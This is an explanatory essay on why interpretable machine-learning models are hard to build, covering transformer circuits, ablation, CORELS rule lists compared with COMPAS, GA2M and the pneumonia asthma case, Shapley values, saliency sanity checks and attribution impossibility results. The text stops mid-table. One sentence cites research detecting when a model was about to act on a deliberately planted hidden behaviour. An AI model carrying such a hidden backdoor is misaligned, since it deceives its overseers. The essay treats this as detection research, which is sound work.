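# Why transparent and interpretable machine-learning models are hard to build

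## What it means to understand a trained model

Interpretability research studies what trained machine-learning models compute and why they produce the outputs they do. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, but in machine learning a developer writes a training procedure that adjusts a set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. This procedure does not require the resulting numbers to make sense to a person. Some models are still easy to understand, such as a medical risk score with three rules. Large language models contain billions of numbers, and their developers mostly do not know which mechanisms produce the models' abilities.

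*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. That is a demanding standard, and much published work has aimed at something looser. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers regularly called models interpretable without defining the term, and that the term seemed to mean different things in different papers.

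### How a network computes

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The number a neuron computes for a given input is its activation, which varies from input to input. Anyone with a copy of a network can print out every parameter and activation, but the printout is hard to understand because it is a very long list of unlabelled numbers.

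The fixed function is simple, but without it a network of any depth would compute only weighted sums of its inputs. If the first layer computed y = 2x1 + 3x2 and the second computed z = 4y, then z would equal 8x1 + 12x2, a single weighted sum. A hundred such layers would also reduce to one, because in matrix notation W2(W1x) = (W2W1)x. The result would be easy to interpret, since raising x1 by one would raise z by eight, whatever the value of x2.

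But such a model can do very little. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* points out the obvious defect that linear models cannot capture an interaction between any two inputs. For example, the logical operation AND outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum w1x1 + w2x2 + b produces those values. The input (0, 0) forces b to be 0, and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then force both weights to be 0, so the output for (1, 1) is 0 instead of 1.

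A simple nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), removes the problem. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A single neuron with this function computes AND, and subtracting that neuron's activation from the sum of the inputs gives OR.

| x1 | x2 | AND: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | OR: x1 + x2 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
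| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The new ability makes the model harder to read. For AND, switching x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by one if x2 is 1 and does nothing if x2 is 0. For OR, the same switch raises the output by one only if x2 is 0. No single number describes the effect of x1 in either case, because the effect depends on x2. A person can list all four combinations of two on-off inputs, but thirty such inputs have more than a billion combinations.

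### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe these running vectors as a "residual stream" that all the layers share. A layer reads from the stream by applying weights to the vector it finds there, and writes to the stream by adding its result back in. Leaving out a rescaling step, one block of the model updates the stream r in two moves:

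r′ = r + Attention(r)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

After the last layer, the stream holds the original token vectors plus everything the layers have added. A final set of weights converts the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For a given position, a head calculates how much weight to put on that position and each earlier one, takes the weighted average of what it has read at those positions, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. Separate groups of parameters determine where the information comes from and what the head copies. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. They are small, ordinary neural networks with a row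 of neurons and a nonlinearity such as ReLU. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), associates them mainly with transforming information and retrieving facts.

The additive structure helps because it lets a researcher write the final vector as a sum with one term for each part of the model. But the terms are not independent, since what a later layer adds depends nonlinearly on what earlier layers put into the stream. The stream also has to carry information from far more neurons than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons already passed outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. The individual entries of the vector have no special status either, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The 712th entry,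 for example, may not mean anything on its own. Elhage and colleagues studied only models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, partly because MLP layers had proved much harder to understand. GPT-3, the large model of the day, had 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers.

### Two routes to a readable model

One response is to build models that are transparent by design, so that people can read the model's structure without needing a separate explanation. The other is to train whatever model performs best and explain it afterwards with a separate method. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) observe that most research effort has gone into the second approach, and argue for more of the first.

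Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree stands for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the learning procedure, for instance well enough to prove that training will converge to a unique solution.

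A model can have one of these properties without the others, so the familiar ranking of model types does not hold for all of them. The mathematics of training a linear model is well understood, while nobody can guarantee in advance that the procedures used to train deep networks will work on a new problem. Yet nobody could simulate a linear model with thousands of inputs, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be easier to understand than a large decision tree. Decomposability is also fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, so a person who reads that weight in isolation may draw the wrong conclusion.

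The three terms remain in use, though their meanings have shifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by them and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, but it takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the calculation from input to output can be inspected. Any network with published parameters would seem to meet that definition, so calling a model "transparent" is not very informative unless the term is defined.

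Explaining a model after the fact preserves all of its predictive performance, but the explanation may not match how the model works. Lipton describes systems in which one model chooses actions and a second learns to produce the kind of commentary that human players gave. The commentary may sound right without reliably reflecting how the first model chose. Models designed to be readable can have the same problem. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. They give the example of attention weights, which researchers had treated as a built-in display of what a language model was using until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

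### Three questions about cause

People who ask for an explanation of a model may want to know what the model outputs, what inside the model causes those outputs, or what causes what in the world the data describe. They often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Lipton recounts a medical case that illustrates the difference, in which a model trained on hospital records to predict death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma.

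This correctly described the model's outputs, and it matched the records, in which asthma patients died less often. To find the internal cause, one would change the asthma entry alone and recompute the prediction. This would show whether that entry itself lowers the predicted risk or whether other entries that tend to accompany it do. Neither result would show whether asthma protects people from pneumonia. It does not; asthma patients died less often because the hospital treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their death rate.

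An explanation can therefore describe a model accurately and still be medically wrong. People just as often confuse a model's outputs with their internal causes. Two models can compute the same outputs in very different ways, as Barez and colleagues stress, so a high test score does not show how a model reached its answers. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. These classifiers label such photographs correctly but can fail on a fish in the sea, where there are no fingers to detect.

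### Faithfulness and ablation

An explanation of a model's internal causes has to be judged by its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not show how the system arrived at any answer.

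Therefore, neither user satisfaction nor user performance can establish faithfulness. Asking people to judge it directly doesn't work either, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so there will always be an input on which the two differ. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and range of inputs. There is no settled way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, and that the results can change with the task or model.

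The most direct available test is ablation, in which the researcher switches off part of the network, or replaces its activation with another value, and observes what happens to the output. This gives better evidence than correlation. If we added a second neuron to the AND network above that copied x1 but had an outgoing weight of zero, its activation would be 1 whenever the network's output was 1. A researcher who only recorded activations would find a correlation and might conclude that the neuron contributed to the output, but setting its activation to zero would leave the output unchanged.

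Activations can also predict a full-scale model's behaviour without causing it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) consider a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a language model will refuse a request. The layer may help to cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may affect both the activations and the refusal, in which case changing the later layer might not change the behaviour. Only an intervention can distinguish these possibilities. When Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence offered for them, about half could be read as stronger than that evidence allowed. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary, such as the verb "encodes", than to unreliable findings. For some purposes, such as triggering an alarm, a reliable correlation is enough. Barez and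 colleagues cite a simple detector that used activations to identify, almost perfectly, when a model was about to follow a deliberately planted hidden behaviour.

Ablation can also mislead, even in the small OR network. With both inputs at 1, setting either x1 or x2 to zero leaves the output at 1. A researcher who tested one input at a time would conclude that neither matters, although setting both to zero changes the output to 0. Large networks often have similar backup routes. The result also depends on which inputs are tested. Zeroing the hidden neuron has no effect on three of the four rows in the table, but changes the output of the last from 1 to 2. The replacement value matters too. If the researcher substitutes the neuron's average activation, 0.25, all four outputs change. An ablation result therefore applies to the particular replacement and inputs tested, and it is more informative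 when removing randomly chosen parts of the same size does less damage, a comparison Barez and colleagues recommend.

Five obstacles recur in real models. First, the models are very large. Second, they are nonlinear, so the effect of one part depends on the state of the others. Third, it is unclear which parts to study. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks store more features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis), and a task may depend on a circuit of connected parts. Fourth, explanations that people find plausible may fail causal tests. Fifth, designing a model to be readable can reduce its accuracy or require more computing power or human labour.

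## Risk scores made from a few readable rules

Courts in the United States use risk scores when they decide on bail, sentencing and parole. One of the most widely used is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Equivant, formerly Northpointe. It uses more than 130 pieces of information to rate a defendant's likelihood of re-arrest from 1 to 10. Its survey includes questions about whether a parent ever went to prison and how often the defendant barely has enough money to get by. The formula is a trade secret, so neither the defendant nor the judge can see how the answers produce the score.

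Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared COMPAS with much simpler models. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for the best short list of if-then rules. They ran it on records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores before trial in 2013 and 2014. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years, as 46% of them did. One of the lists it found goes as follows:

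1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

That is the whole model. For a hypothetical defendant, a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, the first rule does not apply and the second does, so the model predicts re-arrest without using the remaining lines. Her lawyer can see that the prediction would change if she were 24, or if one of the two offences turned out to be a clerical error.

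Angelino and colleagues measured accuracy by splitting the records into ten parts, building a list from nine and testing it on the tenth, until each part had been the test. The resulting lists closely resembled the one above, though their age bands differed slightly. On average, the lists made correct predictions for 66.5% of the people in the test parts, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when a score of 5 or more counted as a prediction of re-arrest. Both figures varied by almost two percentage points from one part to another, so the difference between them is too small to be meaningful. More complex methods, including random forests (which average many decision trees), did no better. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, independently reached a similar result with a linear formula that used only two inputs. They also found COMPAS no more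 accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise.

None of these accuracies is high, since predicting "no re-arrest" for everybody would be right 54% of the time. Like COMPAS, the lists wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this may be because the Black defendants in the data were on average younger and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6). Anyone reading the rules can see that such a disparity could come only from age, criminal record or the one rule that mentions sex, but being readable does not make the rules fair.

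### Rudin's case for replacing black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, uses cases like this one to argue that it is a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She writes that when the columns of a dataset are meaningful in themselves, such as age or number of prior offences, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well once the data has been properly prepared.

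Readability can improve accuracy because it helps people find mistakes in the data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Larger gains came from reading the models, noticing false assumptions about how the data came about, and reprocessing it.

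Rudin also argues that explaining a black box is worse than replacing it. An explanation that matched the black box on every input could take its place, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, the user cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10%. An explanation can also match the black box's outputs while relying on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The same worry applies to LIME and Shapley scores, two popular ways of explaining individual predictions.

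The point about imperfect agreement is weaker than it may seem, because an incomplete explanation can still be faithful enough for its purpose, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. The ProPublica example is a stronger objection, because the explanation in that case may have been wrong about the one thing people wanted to know.

COMPAS is an odd test of whether complexity improves accuracy. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. The random forests are better evidence, since they are complicated and still were no more accurate than the rules.

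Secrecy also causes practical problems. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which they are supposed to weigh separately. Long questionnaires also make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries at random, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries would contain at least one error. But a company can charge for a secret formula far more easily than for three published rules. Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, governments forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least make sellers report how well readable models perform.

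### Why a simple model is likely to exist

Rudin's explanation for the success of simple models starts from the fact that a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. The "Rashomon set", named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, contains every model that is almost as good as the best one. If L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the best model in some large family, the set contains every f in the family for which

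L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point.

The Florida data show why this set can be large. Each test part contained about 692 people. For a model that is right two-thirds of the time, chance alone shifts the measured accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points from one such sample to the next (√(0.665 × 0.335 / 692) ≈ 0.018). A sample of that size cannot separate models that differ by one percentage point, and many dissimilar formulas may fall within that margin. The more of these formulas there are, and the more they vary, the more likely at least one of them is simple.

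This makes a simple model likely but not certain, and Rudin presents it as a theory that further work could support or refute. Similar performance from very different algorithms on the same data is a rough sign of a large Rashomon set. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that algorithms usually do perform similarly on tables of meaningful columns, where even logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, is often hard to beat.

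A large Rashomon set also means that equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it found a list with two rules. This list predicts re-arrest for anyone with more than three priors, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS, but it does not treat everyone as the three-rule list does:

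| Invented defendant | Three-rule list | Two-rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 22, two priors | Re-arrest | Re-arrest |
| Woman, 24, two priors | No re-arrest | Re-arrest |
| Man, 19, no priors | Re-arrest | No re-arrest |

Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But the prediction for the 24-year-old woman depends on which model they choose, and they cannot use accuracy to decide.

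### Why short lists are hard to find

Even if a good short list exists, finding it can take an enormous amount of computation. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

In the re-arrest study, λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be worth including.

The algorithm chose from about 122 candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Order matters, because the first rule that applies to a person decides the prediction. There are about 1.8 million possible ordered lists of three conditions, 25 billion of five, and 5 × 10²⁰ of up to ten. Older methods for building trees avoid this problem by choosing the best-looking condition at each step and never reconsidering it. They are fast, but they can miss conditions that are useful only in combination. Rudin says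 these methods might use 200 conditions where five would do as well. When such a method gives a poor result, nobody can tell whether a better short list exists.

CORELS uses branch-and-bound search, which builds lists one rule at a time and abandons an opening once it can prove that no list starting that way will beat the best one found so far. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of the training cases. With a penalty of 0.005 per rule, its score is 0.335 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.350. Suppose another list opens with two broad rules that already misclassify 34.5% of the cases. Later rules apply only to people whom the first two did not cover, so they cannot correct those mistakes, and each one adds to the penalty. Any list with this opening must therefore score at least 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355. CORELS can discard the opening, along with about 1.7 million lists of up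 to five rules that begin with it.

Two further shortcuts make the search practical. If several openings contain the same conditions in a different order, CORELS keeps only the best one. It also counts errors that no list could avoid. If two people have identical records but only one was re-arrested, any list must be wrong about one of them. Without this second shortcut, the program ran out of memory after more than two hours on the re-arrest data. With all its shortcuts, it examined 28 million openings and proved its answer optimal in about 36 seconds. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to ten rules would have taken 21 million years.

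The proof covers only the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen value of λ. Someone still has to choose sensible conditions. Angelino and colleagues, for example, replaced ProPublica's age groups with finer ones for young people. The search also becomes much slower when a smaller λ allows longer lists. On a smaller problem with 46 conditions, predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on a person they searched, it took 0.6 seconds with λ at 0.04 and almost 27 minutes with λ at 0.0025.

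Point-based scores, which doctors have long drawn up by hand, are hard to build for the same reason. Rudin describes a program that chooses a whole number of points from −10 to 10 for each input. With ten inputs, there are almost 17 trillion combinations. A collaborator had spent months trying to build one such score by trial and error.

### Measured penalties and the replies

Some studies find that readable models are less accurate. In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that on one of the project's datasets, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, much higher than the 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who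 died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Caruana and colleagues went back to a second dataset from the project, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and tried a more flexible kind of readable model. A generalised additive model (GAM) learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. Their version, called GA2M, also includes a few terms for pairs of inputs:

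g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to log-odds, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a learned curve or surface. A doctor can look at a graph of the age curve and see how much age adds to the risk at every point. The team also tested the method on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These were the AUC scores:

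| Model | Return to hospital | Pneumonia deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.7835 | 0.8493 |
| Random forest | 0.7671 | 0.8460 |
| GA2M | 0.7833 | 0.8576 |
| GAM | 0.7795 | 0.8542 |
| Logistic regression | 0.7523 | 0.8432 |

Logistic regression loses some accuracy on the readmission task, but GA2M recovers almost all of it. However, the pneumonia model has 56 terms, too many for anyone to work through in their head as they could with three rules. In Lipton's terms, it is decomposable but not simulatable. Much of the dispute about accuracy is over which of these properties makes a model readable. Rudin and colleagues concede that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, and deny only that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their claim is hard to refute because they also hold that each field should define interpretability for itself.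 If a short list of rules is less accurate, its defenders can switch to a larger model and call that readable too.

Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) extend the additive approach in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*. Their model gives each input, and each selected pair of inputs, its own small neural network and adds the networks' outputs. A graph shows everything each network contributes, so nobody needs to understand the weights inside it. In most cases, the model predicted insurance claims more accurately than the methods they compared it with. This supports Rudin on accuracy, although the model needed extra constraints to keep the curves smooth and the number of terms small.

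People affected by a model may not understand its columns, even when the columns have names. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood the columns in two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about physical signs of smoking. They kept the five best-understood of the ten columns most useful for prediction and still obtained high accuracy. They consider it an open question whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

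The comparisons by Caruana and Angelino are also too old to cover pretrained tabular models, which are neural networks trained on many other tables before they are applied to a new one. A readable model that matched random forests in 2015 might not match a pretrained model.

### What the asthma curve could not show

The 1990s project never used its neural network on patients. A separate rule-based system had learned the misleading asthma pattern described earlier, and the researchers assumed the neural network had learned it too. They knew several ways to correct this error but could not tell what similar errors the network contained, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

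Two decades later, the GA2M model learned the same pattern, and its developers could see it on a graph. Caruana and colleagues point out that an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it to show a higher risk. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but could not confirm this from the model.

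Doctors recognised the asthma curve as misleading because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. If a false pattern agreed with medical opinion, it would look just as clear on the graph, and doctors would probably miss it. A readable model shows what it has learned, but people need outside knowledge to decide whether a pattern reflects a cause.

Editing the model does not supply that knowledge. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool that its developers used to remove the asthma effect from a similar model. They call this a conservative edit, since the true effect may be to raise the risk. They also smoothed out a sudden jump in predicted risk between ages 86 and 87, but noted that finding the true effect of age would require further causal experiments. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a column for treatment intensity and retraining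 the model, which would probably reveal that asthma itself increases the risk. That works only if the hospital recorded the treatment and somebody thinks to include it.

### Whether people catch a readable model's mistakes

Doctors who had time to study a graph caught the asthma error. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether ordinary users also catch mistakes, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. They estimated New York City apartment prices with help from a linear model, which had two inputs for some participants and eight for others. Half of each group saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and the other half saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions.

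In the first experiment, participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs, even though copying the model would have made them more accurate.

The last apartment was deliberately unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

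The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, and that guessing the model's prediction first had pulled their own estimates towards it. In the fourth experiment they dropped the guessing step and showed some participants a warning that the apartment was unusual. Participants who got no warning again corrected the model less if they saw its weights, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

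These participants were members of the public using one simple model, and judges or doctors might behave differently. Still, the result weakens one of Rudin's practical arguments, that a judge who could read COMPAS would see that it does not use the current charge and would allow for that. The apartment model's weights showed just as plainly that it did not account for the balance of bedrooms and bathrooms, yet many participants did not act on this. The researchers had used those weights to find this weakness and design the test around it, so readability did help people who had time to look for weaknesses.

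### Pixels and word fragments

All of these models depend on columns that mean something on their own. An image classifier receives the brightness of thousands of pixels. A rule such as "if the pixel in row 40, column 112 is dark, predict dog" would be easy to follow but useless, because the same part of the dog would fall on a different pixel if the camera moved slightly. Language models have a similar problem, because a fragment such as "un" or "ing" means little without the words around it.

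Rudin accepts that using only a short list of pixels would not make an image model interpretable. Rudin and colleagues also acknowledge that neural networks currently have the advantage on images, sound and text. They propose networks whose intermediate steps people can recognise, such as comparing part of a photograph with a typical bird's head. The network has to learn those steps from the pixels, so even a model designed to be readable contains a large component that nobody can read directly.

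## Scores that say which inputs mattered

The most common way to explain a model after training is to score how much each input contributed to a particular output. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that the length of the loan lowered their score by 12 points and that a steady job raised it by 5. Researchers call this "feature attribution", where "feature" means an input. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues write in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) that companies mainly rely on after-the-fact explanations, even for insurance and loans, because they usually lack the expertise to build an interpretable model that can compete with an off-the-shelf network.

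Besides Rudin's general objection to explaining black boxes, attribution scores face a more specific problem, which already appears in the AND and OR networks.

### Shapley values

In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley proposed a formula for dividing a payoff among players in a game who had earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based their attribution method, SHAP, on this formula. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and its output as the payoff.

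The user first chooses a baseline, which stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Let v(T) be the model's output when the inputs in the set T keep their actual values and all the others take their baseline values. The score of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ [t! (n − t − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The sum runs over every set T of inputs that leaves out i, n is the total number of inputs, and t is the number in T. We start from the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time. The Shapley value of input i is the average change in the output when we switch i, taken over every possible order. The inputs' scores add up to the actual output minus the baseline output.

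With two inputs there are only two orders. Take (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the actual input:

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output if x1 switches first | 0 | 1 |
| Change in output if x1 switches second | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output if x1 alone goes back to 0 | 0 | 1 |

The figures for x2 are the same. If these were loan models, with x1 for a steady job and x2 for savings, an applicant who lost their job would lose the loan under AND but keep it under OR. Yet both models would give the applicant's inputs the same scores.

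A different averaging formula would not help, because one number per input cannot express an interaction. The scores have to add up to 1, so any method that treats the two inputs alike must give each 0.5.

### Saliency maps and LIME

A saliency map shows the scores for an image by colouring each pixel. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Other versions multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, or average it along a straight path from the baseline to the image (Integrated Gradients). Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at each step back through the network. GradCAM uses the gradient at a late layer to draw a coarser map, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together.

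LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of the linear model are the scores.

Gradients can distinguish AND from OR. At (1, 1), the gradient is 1 for both of AND's inputs and 0 for both of OR's, which correctly predicts that a slight decrease in either input lowers AND's output but not OR's. But the zeros could also suggest that OR's output does not depend on its inputs. Integrated Gradients gives every input 0.5 again, because each output rises along only half of the path, the second half for AND and the first for OR. LIME would also give every input a weight of 0.5 if it counted all four input combinations equally.

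### Maps that survive when the network does not

A saliency map that traces the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of why a network answered "bird". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on a large collection of photographs, with random numbers. They did this one block at a time, from the output back to the input, redrawing the maps after each step. They did the same with smaller networks that classified clothing and handwritten digits.

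The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers destroyed. The maps that stayed the same therefore could not have helped anyone find a fault in the weights.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks had become random, but the signs of the scores, which distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. Both methods multiply another quantity by the image, so the product still looks like the image even when that quantity is noise. Adebayo and colleagues found that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces very similar pictures.

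They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of these checks depend on the task and the data. It used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A method that fails a check on one dataset may therefore be useful on another. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is reliable, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

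### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from a broad class of scores. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but the theorem does not cover LIME or the plain gradient.

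The question is how the output responds when one input moves within some range around its present value. A loan applicant might want to know whether asking for a longer loan would help. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously, and the baseline includes some values outside the range in question.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in any chosen way inside the range and follow a simple piecewise-linear function outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

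Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide between two possible responses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Let p be the worst-case probability of a correct decision when the first is true, and q the same for the second. By the theorem, p + q ≤ 1, and flipping a coin already achieves p + q = 1.

A model with one input shows why. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score at x = 1 to equal f(1) − f(0). If f(x) = x, the score is 1 and the output is rising at x = 1. Another model's output might start at 0, climb to 2 at x = 0.5 and fall back to 1 at x = 1. Its score is also 1, but its output is falling at x = 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a pair exists for any score and any two local responses. On-off inputs do not satisfy the first assumption, so AND and OR are only an analogy for the theorem.

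This is a worst-case result, but the scores also often fail outside the worst case. For one family of simple polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction of the response at least a quarter of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores showed which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

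Even with this theorem, the scores recover a model's behaviour exactly if the model is linear, and the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes to the inputs. For larger changes, a researcher can test the model by running it on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten inputs and a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

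### What people do with the scores

In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 people in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan. One group got no explanation. A second saw the Shapley values of a small neural network, and a third saw a transparent model that added up points. The fourth learned how much the loan's amount or length would have to change for the network to approve it.

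| | No explanation | Shapley values | Transparent model |
|---|---|---|---|
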